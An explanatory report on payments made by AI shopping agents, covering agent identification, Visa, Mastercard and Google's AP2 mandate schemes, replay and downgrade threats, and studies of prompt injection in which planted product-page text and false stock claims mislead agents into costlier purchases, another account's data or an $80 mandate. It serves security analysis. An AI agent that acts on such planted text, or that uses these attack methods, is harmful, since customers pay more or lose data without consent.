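Shops can identify an agent if it signs its web requests. The agent's developer creates a pair of digital keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the shop checks the signature with the public key. Only someone holding the private key can produce a signature that passes. If the signature also covers the shop's address, the time and a single-use number, a thief who copies the request cannot use it at another shop or send it again later.

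Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to secure communication between merchants and AI agents during a transaction, according to FStech's *Banks, bots and buying*. The protocol relies on signatures that the merchant checks, while Mastercard Agent Pay uses payment tokens issued to agents. For the merchant, the important part of Agent Pay is that it marks the purchase as an agent's. Mastercard says that in the first Australian purchases made this way, the issuer, the acquirer and the merchant could all recognize that an agent had carried out the transaction.

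A shop may accept an agent's signature, but if the payment message doesn't show it, the card issuer still sees an unfamiliar machine in a data center. Visa gives agent purchases separate identifiers so that banks can adapt their risk rules.

An agent's signature can make several fraud signals useful again. The merchant no longer has to guess from pointer movements whether a visitor is a bot, and traffic from a data center is no longer suspicious when the data center belongs to a known provider. The merchant can also keep a history for each agent and compare a burst of orders with that provider's usual traffic. An attacker who only claims to be a well-known agent fails the signature check. This works only if merchants can find out who owns each key and which developers to trust. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are working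 with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol.

A valid signature shows only that the request came from the holder of a particular key, normally a particular agent, and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. It does not show that the agent is acting sensibly or that its user would approve. If text on a product page misleads the agent into ordering the €115 shoes instead of the €80 pair, its signature on that order is just as valid. A merchant or bank that treats a signature as a sign of low risk may then be more likely to approve the bad purchase.

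Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, considers even identity unsettled. In *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026), Shikiar asks who or what is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone would confirm it. Shikiar wants open standards for proving that a person authorized the purchase and within what limits, which requires much more than identifying the software.

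### Amazon, Perplexity and the undisclosed agent

These schemes depend on agents using them. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an agent that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon objected that the agent did this without disclosing that it was software. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user has the user's permissions and does not need to identify itself. The public dispute began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026).

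In March 2026 a court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping tools from Amazon (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the ban on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the tool had "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026).

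Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, so Perplexity may continue shopping on Amazon for its users, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerned a temporary order and did not decide the lawsuit, which was still under way when the ban was lifted, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

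Rijo concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic. That is probably too sweeping, because the court refused to order Perplexity to stay away but did not order Amazon to let it in. In September Amazon announced that it was blocking Meta's Muse, according to *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

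The court's view that the user is the one visiting the site may be legally correct, but it does little to help a shop score a payment for fraud risk. An undisclosed agent in the customer's browser uses the customer's device, address and account, and the shop may mistake its behavior for the customer's. Some developers will have good commercial reasons not to identify their agents as long as shops use identification to block competitors' agents as well as to detect fraud.

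### What six banks want to see

On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, NatWest, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, a set of principles for agent shopping. NatWest (2026) confirms that it worked on the principles with other global banks. The Express Tribune reports that the banks found customers enthusiastic, but worried that agents might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to fraud. The banks also said that the technology was moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Darth Sahara adds that they warned of criminals who take over or impersonate agents and merchants.

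The banks give the example of agents that ask customers for their card details and type them into websites. If nothing marks such a payment as an agent's, the issuer sees what looks like an ordinary purchase with a card number and cannot apply any rules it has written for agents. The banks also object to agents that steer customers toward payment methods with weaker protections. They have a commercial interest in this, since a customer who pays some other way may not be using their cards, but the customer would lose the protection.

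The banks plan to discuss with policymakers a requirement to disclose when an AI agent is involved in a transaction. This would address undisclosed agents, although criminals would be far less likely to comply than honest developers. The banks also want agents' decisions to be more transparent, and consumers and merchants to be free to choose which AI shopping services they use. That freedom presumably lets merchants refuse an agent, which would conflict with a customer's wish to use it everywhere.

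The banks' most ambitious request is for an auditable record of each purchase, covering what the customer asked for, what authority they granted, and what happened before and after payment (PYMNTS, *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome*, 2026). For the €115 shoes, this record would let the bank read the instruction to spend at most €120. If it also covered the agent's search, the bank could see that the agent had passed over a suitable pair for €80.

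## How can permission given to an agent be recorded and checked?

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is the most detailed public design for such a record. It leaves out some of what the six banks asked for, but it records what the customer allowed and which purchase the agent made. On 28 April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. PYMNTS reports that a FIDO working group will review and develop it, so version 0.2 is probably not final. AP2 covers only permission and payment. A separate system, such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, handles the catalog and the basket.

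### Five roles, one of them closed to language models

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

- The shopping agent, AP2's name for a payment agent, finds the goods, fills the basket and makes the purchase.
- The merchant supplies the order and answers for its contents and price.
- The credential provider, often a digital wallet, holds the customer's payment methods and releases a payment token for a purchase.
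- The merchant payment processor handles the payment for the shop.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the customer reads and approves what the agent may do.

One company may play several roles, or all of them. If an agent's developer also ran the approval screen and the wallet, only the shop and its processor could independently check the developer's work.

AP2 is designed for a shopping agent run by a language model and permits language models in most other roles, but it forbids them on the trusted surface, the screen that turns the customer's approval into a signature. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. If text on a product page could influence the trusted surface, the screen might show one purchase and sign for another, and every later check would accept the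 result. Suitable screens include a bank's app, a phone's operating system, a browser, or a part of the agent's own app that runs ordinary program code.

Even if language models are kept out, the screen can still misstate what the customer is signing. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 0.2, treats accurate display as a separate requirement that a deployment can fail.

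### Two mandates in two forms

AP2 calls its signed records mandates. The checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy the goods, and the payment mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the processor that the agent may pay for them. Because the mandates are separate, the payment firms need not learn what is in the basket.

A closed mandate names a specific purchase. An open mandate sets constraints, which are conditions that a program can check.

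| | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | The exact order, as the shop signed it | Permitted shops and acceptable items |
| Payment mandate | The exact amount, payee and payment method | Limits on amount, payees, payment methods, dates and repeated use |

AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to turn a customer's approval into a signature. In the first, an outside issuer such as a bank gives the customer a digital credential in advance, and the trusted surface signs with the credential's key. In the second, the agent's provider shows the mandate on its own screen and signs with the company's key. The second way is easier to start with because the customer needs no credential, but each shop then has to decide which providers to trust. The signature is also weaker evidence, since it is only the provider's word that the customer agreed, and in a dispute about the agent's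 mistake the provider would be vouching for its own product.

### When the customer approves the finished purchase

Suppose that the customer asks for running shoes for at most €120 and stays nearby. A misled agent settles on the €115 pair. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the human-present flow, which would run like this:

1. The agent puts the shoes in a basket and goes to the checkout. The shop signs the checkout, a file listing the item, the price and the terms of sale.
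2. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods the customer has, and picks a card.
3. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, and passes both to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface shows the order and asks the customer to approve it, for example with a fingerprint. It then signs both mandates and returns them to the agent.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and creates a payment token. The card network may take part in this step.
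6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the order it signed, then asks its processor to take the payment.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

The card issuer still approves or declines the payment. Any party may also demand an extra check through 3-D Secure, which the customer must complete on a trusted surface.

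The checkout mandate and the payment mandate both contain the same hash, computed from the checkout that the shop signed. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. If somebody attaches the €115 payment mandate to another order, the hashes won't match and the payment should fail. AP2 also requires a kind of signature with a random component. Without the random component, a payment firm could guess what the customer bought by hashing likely orders until one matched.

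This gives the customer slightly better information than strong customer authentication does, because the order on the screen includes the shoes as well as the amount and the payee, though not the €80 pair. Even according to AP2's specification, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job when the customer approves the finished order. The human-present flow mainly adds evidence, in the form of a signed statement of the goods that the customer agreed to buy.

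### When the customer approves only the conditions

Now suppose the customer gives the same instruction and leaves for work. Before they go, someone has to turn "running shoes for at most €120" into constraints, and in AP2 the agent does this.

The payment mandate can set the €120 maximum from the instruction, but the goods are harder to specify. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two constraints, a list of permitted shops and a list of acceptable items with their product numbers. Neither can express "running shoes" as a category. The agent must therefore either search first and name particular pairs, or leave out the item constraint and limit the purchase only by amount and shop. Suppose it finds the €80 pair and the €115 pair at two different shops and lists both.

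The trusted surface shows these conditions to the customer, who approves them with a fingerprint. The surface then signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, after which the customer can leave. Both mandates contain the agent's public key. The payment mandate also contains the hash of the checkout mandate, so nobody can pair the payment mandate with a more permissive list of goods.

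Later the agent orders the €115 pair, and the shop signs the checkout as before. This time the agent writes the closed mandates and signs them with its private key, so a thief who copies the open mandate cannot close it without that key. Each closed mandate also contains the hash of the open mandate it relies on, so nobody can switch it to an open mandate with looser conditions without detection. AP2 suggests keeping the private key away from the language model and having ordinary code inspect each closed mandate before signing it.

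The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, and the open and closed checkout mandates to the shop. It reveals only the parts each recipient needs. For example, the shoe shop can see that it is on the customer's list without seeing which rival is also on it.

The recipients then check the conditions. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints in addition to the two on the checkout side.

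| Constraint | In the example | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted shops | The two shops | Merchant |
| Acceptable items and quantity | One pair, from a list of two | Merchant |
| Amount range | Up to €120 | Credential provider, and the network if involved |
| Permitted payees | The two shops | Credential provider, and the network if involved |
| Permitted payment methods | The customer's usual card | Credential provider, and the network if involved |
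| Permitted payment initiation firms | Not used | Credential provider, and the network if involved |
| Dates for the payment | This week | Credential provider, and the network if involved |
| Repeated use | Not used | Credential provider, and the network if involved |
| Total budget for repeated use | Not used | Credential provider, and the network if involved |
| Link to the open checkout mandate | Its hash | Credential provider, and the network if involved |

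The processor has a narrower job. It checks that the payment token belongs to this order and that the mandates inside it match.

The €115 purchase passes every test because the shoes and the shop are on the lists and the price is below the maximum. If the agent had listed only the €80 pair, the shop should have refused the order.

A recipient must treat any constraint it does not recognize as failed. It can then return an error that brings the customer back to approve the final purchase, which makes the flow a human-present one. A shop can also ask for the customer if the request is too vague for the shop to be sure it can supply the right thing.

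AP2's own example is more restrictive than the running shoes one. It permits one product, a limited-edition sneaker, from one shop, for up to $200, and the agent buys it at $199. The agent decides almost nothing except when to buy, and the mandate specifies nearly everything the customer cares about. A mandate covers less of what the customer cares about when the customer wants the agent to choose, which is what many people would want an agent for.

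Version 0.2 of AP2 is also ambiguous about the unit of the maximum amount, which implementers will need to settle. It defines the amount as a whole number of cents, and the worked example gives $200 as 20000, but a shorter example on the same page gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. If one firm wrote a customer's €120 limit as 12000 cents and another read the number as euros, the limit would become €12,000.

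### Using a permission twice

Replay is the reuse of a genuine permission. An attacker, or a faulty agent that retries after a slow reply, presents a valid mandate a second time, and the customer pays twice.

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) examined this risk in AP2 as it stood in February 2026, two months before version 0.2. They found that the specification required checks of signatures and expiry dates but did not require that a mandate be accepted only once. It also did not require a check at payment that the mandate had reached the shop and task it was meant for. A valid mandate could therefore authorize the wrong purchase. It could also leak through developers' debugging logs.

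A simulation compared four versions of a checking program. The first checked only signatures and expiry, and it stopped none of the attacks. The second also accepted each mandate only once, which stopped repeats at the same shop but did not stop mandates from being redirected elsewhere. The third instead tied each mandate to its shop and task, which stopped redirected mandates but not repeats at the same shop. The fourth did both and stopped every attack without refusing any legitimate request. It took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second.

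A program that remembers used mandates will always refuse one it has seen, so the perfect score is not very surprising. The more useful finding is that neither check can replace the other and both add little overhead. The first version's score of zero applies to a firm that does only what the specification required, and a careful payment firm could have refused duplicates anyway.

Version 0.1 used separate intent, cart and payment mandates, according to documentation from the software vendor FARIGATE. Version 0.2 replaced them with checkout and payment mandates, each in open and closed form. It deals with redirection fairly thoroughly, because both closed mandates refer by hash to the same signed checkout, the shop must compare that hash with the latest version of the order, and the open mandate works only with the named agent's key.

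AP2's protection against repeated use is weaker. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present it again unless it receives a signed receipt showing that the recipient rejected the first attempt. The shopping agent is responsible for following this rule, though AP2 treats it as a potential attacker. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to. Nobody can check the constraints on budgets and repeated use without a running count, and an ordinary single purchase has none. A misled agent could in principle use the customer's open mandates to buy both pairs for €195 in total, with each payment under the €120 maximum. Whether the second payment went through would depend on how careful the credential provider was.

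Aviv and colleagues (August 2026) still list replay among 48 threats to version 0.2. They score it 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 where several agents work together, just below the 7.0 at which they call a threat high. They also showed that an agent that identifies the protocol carelessly can end up dealing with a shop on version 0.1, which lacks the new defenses, and that all the later signature checks still pass. The Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) has a partial safeguard. Once a shop and an agent platform have agreed to use AP2, neither may go back to an unprotected checkout. But the downgrade that Aviv and colleagues demonstrated happens before any such agreement, while the agent is still finding out what the shop supports.

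### What a valid chain proves

If all the signatures and hashes are right, a bank or court can be fairly confident that somebody with access to the customer's credential, or to the provider's signing key, approved the conditions, and that the agent named in the open mandate closed it. It can be equally confident that the shop offered this order at this price and that nobody altered the documents later. This is much stronger evidence than a signed web request. If each party does its checks, the shoe shop also cannot turn €115 into €130 after the agent has signed, and the agent cannot pay a third shop.

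The chain does not prove that the conditions match what the customer asked for. AP2 does not specify how an agent works out what its user wants, and the agent writes the text of both mandates. A misunderstood request can therefore get a valid signature unless the customer notices the mistake when reading the trusted surface.

Aviv and colleagues built a case in which that safeguard failed, using their own test system because no complete public AP2 deployment was available. A user asked for one camera for no more than $50. After receiving misleading information from a merchant, the agent wrote an open mandate that allowed up to $80 and named no permitted payee. Another part of the agent should have caught the difference, but an earlier change to its instructions had made it too lenient. The trusted surface showed the $80 ceiling and described it as headroom for the checkout, so the user approved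 it. The merchant then charged $80 for the camera, and every signature was valid.

Their remedy is a stricter trusted surface that would show the exact maximum, flag a mandate that names no payee, and reject an amount above the user's limit. The last check is difficult because it works only if the trusted surface gets the limit from somewhere other than the agent. A customer who types "at most €120" into a chat has told only the language model. They would have to enter the number again on the trusted surface, which more or less means writing the constraint themselves. That seems reasonable for a single number, but it would be tedious for a long list of requirements.

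Some wishes, such as "the cheapest pair that fits", have no matching constraint type. Anyone may define a new type by specifying its format and how to evaluate it. To check "cheapest", the shop or the credential provider would need current prices and sizes from competing shops, and would have to treat the constraint as failed until it had them.

Another problem is that the shop, which gains from the sale, checks the lists of permitted shops and items. The credential provider sees the amount and the payee but normally not the goods. If a dishonest shop accepted an order for shoes that were not on the list, the credential provider would have no reason to stop the payment. Somebody would have to compare the two mandates to discover the mismatch.

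An investigator would normally read the two mandates together in a dispute. Both contain the same hash, so the investigator can match them and see the order, the conditions and the receipts. AP2 does not yet define how long anyone must keep these documents, or how the bank can automatically get the checkout mandate from the shop or the agent. The defined fields also do not include the customer's original words or the products the agent rejected. For the €115 shoes, the file would show that the customer approved two pairs and the agent bought one of them.

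A payment mandate can include risk data, which are signals about the transaction that help payment firms decide whether to ask for more proof. AP2 is designed for the trusted surface to collect this data. However, Aviv and colleagues found that in the reference implementation, the shopping agent fills in this field and nobody checks where the values came from. Someone using a stolen card through their own agent could describe the payment as low-risk and avoid being asked for more proof. The remedy is to accept risk data only if a party entitled to supply it has signed it.

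### Mastercard's signed record and its tokens

Mastercard has developed a record of the customer's permission and, separately, a payment credential for agents. It developed the record, called Verifiable Intent, with Google and gave it to the FIDO Alliance. Mastercard says Verifiable Intent builds on existing specifications from FIDO, EMVCo and two internet standards bodies.

Verifiable Intent has up to three signed layers. According to a summary by the Legal Context Protocol, the card issuer signs the first layer, which links the customer's identity to a payment method and lasts about a year, and the customer signs the second, which contains the purchase or the conditions on it. The project's description, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, distinguishes two modes. In the immediate mode, the customer confirms the final values and the agent only passes them on, so two layers are enough. In the autonomous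 mode, the customer sets constraints, and the agent adds a third layer for the purchase it has put together.

Verifiable Intent is similar in structure to AP2's closed and open mandates, but its chain begins with the card issuer, whereas AP2 also accepts a chain that begins with the agent's provider. A bank can more easily trust a record that starts with its own signature. Verifiable Intent's promoters intend issuers, networks and merchants to be able to check the record independently. The specification does not claim to satisfy strong customer authentication, and it does not cover disputes.

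Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as coordinating permission and Verifiable Intent as proving it. In practice the two overlap, because AP2's mandates are already signed evidence and Verifiable Intent's layers contain mandates of their own. The FIDO working group will presumably have to decide which parts to merge.

Mastercard's Agentic Tokens are payment tokens that the network issues to registered agents. Each payment carries a changing verification code in the ordinary card fields, so a shop can accept it without new software. The network can check that the code is genuine and that the token is being used as intended. The shop doesn't see the customer's conditions, so it has none to check. This makes tokens much easier to introduce than mandates, but they are poorer evidence of the customer's permission. A token can show that the network allowed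 an agent to pay, but the customer's agreement to its limits is recorded by whoever set up the token.

Verifiable Intent and Agent Pay should eventually work together, with the signed record showing why a token exists and what it can be used to buy. According to PPC Land, Mastercard said at launch that tools for combining them would come later.

### Visa and the Agentic Commerce Protocol

Visa Intelligent Commerce, announced in April 2025, is similar to Mastercard's tokens. An agent receives a payment token, and the customer sets spending limits and conditions. The agent's provider shares information about the purchase with Visa, which uses it to enforce those limits and to help with disputes. Visa therefore does roughly what the credential provider and the network do in AP2. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol only identifies the agent to the shop and does not replace these controls.

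OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, together with a feature that let ChatGPT users buy inside a conversation. The protocol has the simplest permission record of the schemes discussed here. When the customer confirms a purchase, OpenAI sends the shop's payment processor the payment details and an allowance that names one merchant and one checkout session and sets a maximum amount and an expiry time. The processor returns a token, and OpenAI passes it to the shop, which uses it to collect the payment. Stripe calls its version of this token a Shared Payment Token.

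For the €115 shoes, the customer would see the order in ChatGPT and press a button. The processor would then refuse a charge above the allowance or from a different shop. The customer signs nothing that the shop or the bank could later check for itself. In a dispute over what the customer saw, the evidence would be OpenAI's record of the conversation and the confirmation. The design assumes that the customer is present and approves a known basket, so it doesn't have to turn a loose instruction into constraints.

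| Scheme | What records the permission | Who enforces the limits |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Mandates that the customer's credential or the agent's provider signs | Merchant, credential provider and network |
| Verifiable Intent | A record that the issuer, the customer and sometimes the agent each sign in turn | Merchant, network and issuer |
| Mastercard's Agentic Tokens | The settings behind a token that the network issues | Network |
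| Visa's tokens for agents | The customer's limits and conditions, as Visa receives them | Network |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | An allowance that OpenAI sends after the customer confirms | The shop's payment processor |

### What people can use

The schemes with the simplest records reached customers first. ChatGPT users in the United States could buy from Etsy sellers when the Agentic Commerce Protocol launched, and Mastercard's Agent Pay has processed real purchases in Australia. Both work largely with the card systems that shops already have.

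The signed records are further from public use. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, live or prototype, and Google's published code covered only part of the protocol. Firms may be using parts of it privately. But most of what is known about how well mandates work comes from the specification, a simulation and a test system that researchers built. None of these measured how card networks or issuers would respond to a wrong purchase made under a valid mandate.

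## How can text an agent reads cause a wrong payment?

AP2's signatures protect a purchase only after the agent has chosen it, and the agent chooses it while reading product pages, reviews and messages from shops. Anyone who can write text the agent reads can try to change the purchase, and if they succeed, every later check still passes.

### Why the agent cannot ignore the page

A language model receives the user's request and the product page as one continuous text, so developers have to add a boundary between the two. They commonly train the model to treat retrieved text as data and ignore any commands in it, or run a separate program that scans the page for text resembling a command.

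These defenses suit attacks that give the agent a command. But a shopping agent has to act on what it reads. If the page lists the shoes at €130, the agent should reject them, and if the customer's size has sold out, it should look elsewhere. A false statement about price or stock changes the purchase in the same way, and it contains no command for the model to disregard.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. An agent's decision to pay should depend on whether the approval really happened, which the email can't prove. An agent that ignored all such statements would also refuse refunds that the head of department had approved.

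Researchers tested two defenses against injected commands on 4,200 pairs of emails to an AI email assistant. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. Two detection programs from Meta could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A Llama model with extra training against injected commands did worse than the ordinary model. When the user had asked only for a summary, neither model should have replied, but the ordinary one replied to about half the emails and the specially trained one to more than 85%. The researchers suspect that the training covered the typical form of an injected command and taught the model little about permission. The percentages don't carry over to shopping, because the test used emails and one family of open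 models, but shopping agents face the same difficulty in handling claims of permission.

### Three ways a purchase goes wrong

Misleading text can affect whose payment details the agent fetches, what it puts in the basket, or which product it prefers. This grouping follows *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), a study of AP2's sample shopping agent.

To find out which payment methods are available, the agent must name an account to a wallet. If text on a page gets the agent to name someone else's account, the wallet may return that person's details, typically a label such as the card brand and last four digits. The label is not a usable card number, but a dishonest shop may be able to read the conversation that contains it. AP2's constraints cannot prevent this, because the lookup happens before any basket or mandate exists. The wallet could prevent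 it with an ordinary access check that limits its answers to the signed-in customer's account.

An altered basket has an item the customer did not ask for, a higher price than the shop displayed, or a different seller. Anyone who kept a copy of the listing can find the change by comparing it with the signed order.

When false text misleads an agent about which product to buy, the payment shows no discrepancy. Suppose a customer lets an agent spend up to €120 on running shoes, and the seller of a €115 pair posts text falsely saying that an €80 pair is no longer available. The agent reads this and buys the €115 pair from that seller at the listed price. The order matches both the listing and the customer's permission, but the customer has paid €35 more than necessary.

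### Tests on AP2 shopping agents

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (January 2026) seem to have published the earliest test of prompt injection against AP2, in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a working version of AP2's human-present flow, with one agent each for the customer, shop, payment processor and wallet, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Every trial used the same request for outdoor basketball shoes.

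In ten trials without an attack, the agent's suggestions matched the request. In ten trials with instructions planted in a product's description, the agent ranked that product first every time. The ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted in six of those trials. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so it is harder to tell how much the planted text contributed.

Another ten trials tested whether the agent would reveal a different customer's data. It did so in two and made a partial attempt in three more. The attacker was a dishonest user, not a shop, so the result is mainly a warning to wallet providers that let an agent decide whose account it is dealing with.

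Ten trials per condition are enough to show that an attack is possible but too few to measure its success rate precisely. With ten successes in ten trials, the usual 95% interval for the true rate extends down to 72%, and with two successes it runs from 6% to 51%. Ranking first also doesn't guarantee that a product is bought, because in the human-present flow the customer still reviews the basket.

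In September, Louck and colleagues published a larger test in which the attacker was always a dishonest shop and the customer was honest. They ran AP2's unmodified version 0.2 sample code on their own machines with 51 fictional customers. The main results come from Google's inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite models, which the sample agents use by default. The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the attack achieved its goal.

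| Outcome | Model | Test runs | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another account's details fetched | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | 79–96% |
| Basket altered | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | 42–69% |
| Worse offer chosen | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% | 63–81% |

The researchers counted a lookup only if the wallet returned the other customer's details, and they judged baskets by the signed order. For misled choices, they scored the agent's recommendation, which a customer who was present could still refuse. The table's rates can't be used to rank the attacks, because the last row uses a newer model. The older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, recommended the worse offer in 23.3% of runs, about a third as often as the newer one.

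Louck and colleagues reached the high rates by rewording their attacks over three rounds against the same undefended agent. Lookups of the wrong account rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%, and altered baskets from 14% to 34% and then 56%. A careless attacker would probably get results closer to the initial rates. But a serious attacker could refine attacks in the same way, because AP2's sample code is public and anyone can rent the same models.

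The sample agent in these tests left the constraints in its mandates empty, with no maximum amount or list of permitted payees. A live payment service should set these limits, which would have stopped some of the altered baskets. They would do little when an agent is misled into choosing something within the customer's limit, like the €115 shoes.

Aviv and colleagues, whose August analysis of AP2 version 0.2 contains the $80 camera purchase, listed 48 threats and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one way of deploying AP2. For each threat, they average two scores out of ten, one for ordinary software severity and one for features peculiar to agents, such as memory and independent action. They then reduce the average by 3% because the attacks exist only as demonstrations. Misleading the agent before anything is signed scores 8.3 for severity and 6.5 for agent features, giving a final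 score of 7.2, just inside the high band.

Eight outside raters applied the same method to part of the catalog, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same risk band as the original. This is good evidence that the method is consistent, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would work. The researchers demonstrated all eight high-risk threats but did not report success rates.

Several of the eight demonstrations do not involve misleading text. In one, a small merchant obtains payment tokens belonging to a rival's customers, because the wallet service that both merchants use doesn't record which merchant each token belongs to. Making the agent harder to mislead would not prevent this.

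### Do better models resist?

More expensive models can be misled too. Louck and colleagues repeated the misled-choice test on seventeen Google models, from small ones that anyone can download to the more expensive Pro models. All seventeen were misled some of the time, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. The researchers also tested one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Model | Developer | Worse offer chosen |
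|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | Google | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro at first appeared to resist every attack, but the researchers found that a length limit had cut off its replies before it named a product, and their scoring had counted those replies as refusals. Results near zero need this kind of check, so they also read Claude Opus 5's replies by hand. Opus 5 declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, asked the shop about availability to verify the claim about stock, or proposed something else.

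A related test compared planted orders with planted factual claims. Recent Claude Opus models followed an order to promote a product in about 4% of 90 scenarios, and xAI's Grok models did so in more than half. When a factual claim with the same aim replaced the order, 27 models from six developers acted on it in 71.8% of cases overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the order in 7 of 90 scenarios and acted on the claim in 9 of 32. The comparison is rough because the two sets of scenarios differ, but it fits the explanation that training models to resist commands does little to make them resist factual claims. Opus 5 acted on none of the 32 claims, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, acted on one.

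Louck and colleagues conclude that a model's developer, price and capability do not predict its resistance. The evidence supports this well within Google's range of models. Outside that range, the two models that resisted are both reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, so capability may still help when a developer trains for this weakness. A company choosing a model for a payment agent would have to test it, since price and developer are not dependable guides.

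The weakness also appears outside AP2, in two other systems for running agents. The false claim led the agent to choose the more expensive product in 30 of 30 runs on Fetch.ai's uAgents and 29 of 30 on the CoralOS marketplace. Without the claim, the agent never chose that product in 30 runs on each system.

The researchers also tested Google's own consumer assistant to see whether the protections in a released product make a difference. When they pasted the false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched a web page containing one of four versions of such a claim, it recommended the more expensive product in 7, 11, 12 and 12 of 12 trials. The premium model did so in 11 of 13 trials. The assistant never recommended the more expensive product when the page lacked such a claim. The samples are small, and the assistant only recommended products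 and made no payments. Still, the results suggest that its filter checked what the user typed but missed misleading text from the web, where a shopping agent gets most of its information.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which language models acted for invented customers and businesses, searching, negotiating and making payments. Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents. Under prompt injection, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the manipulative business, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sent it none. Louck and colleagues found an equally wide gap between models a year later.

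### What has turned up on real websites

Outside the laboratory, there is plenty of evidence that people plant text for AI systems to find, and some evidence that a few of them do it to get money. So far, there is no evidence that a customer's agent has lost money this way.

In the widest search, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages across 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly one page in 100,000. A few recurring templates accounted for most of them. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, so a person shopping on the same site would not see them. Not all of these instructions are criminal, since site owners also plant them to interfere with AI systems that collect their content. Unit 42 (2026), the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had also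 reported planted instructions on live pages in March.

In April, Google published the results of a search for known injection phrases in a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Gemini sorted the matches, and staff checked the remainder by hand. They found pranks, attempts to shape AI summaries or keep AI systems away, and businesses trying to get assistants to promote them over competitors. A small number of injections aimed to steal data or delete files. These malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most authors seemed to be experimenting or joking and the methods were crude.

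Google's report has no category for payments. The payment fraud cases that some press accounts credit to Google come from the security company Forcepoint, which published its findings the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Forcepoint researcher Sewani describes ten injections on live sites, two of them about money. One aimed to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal, and the other tried to route donations to a Stripe payment page.

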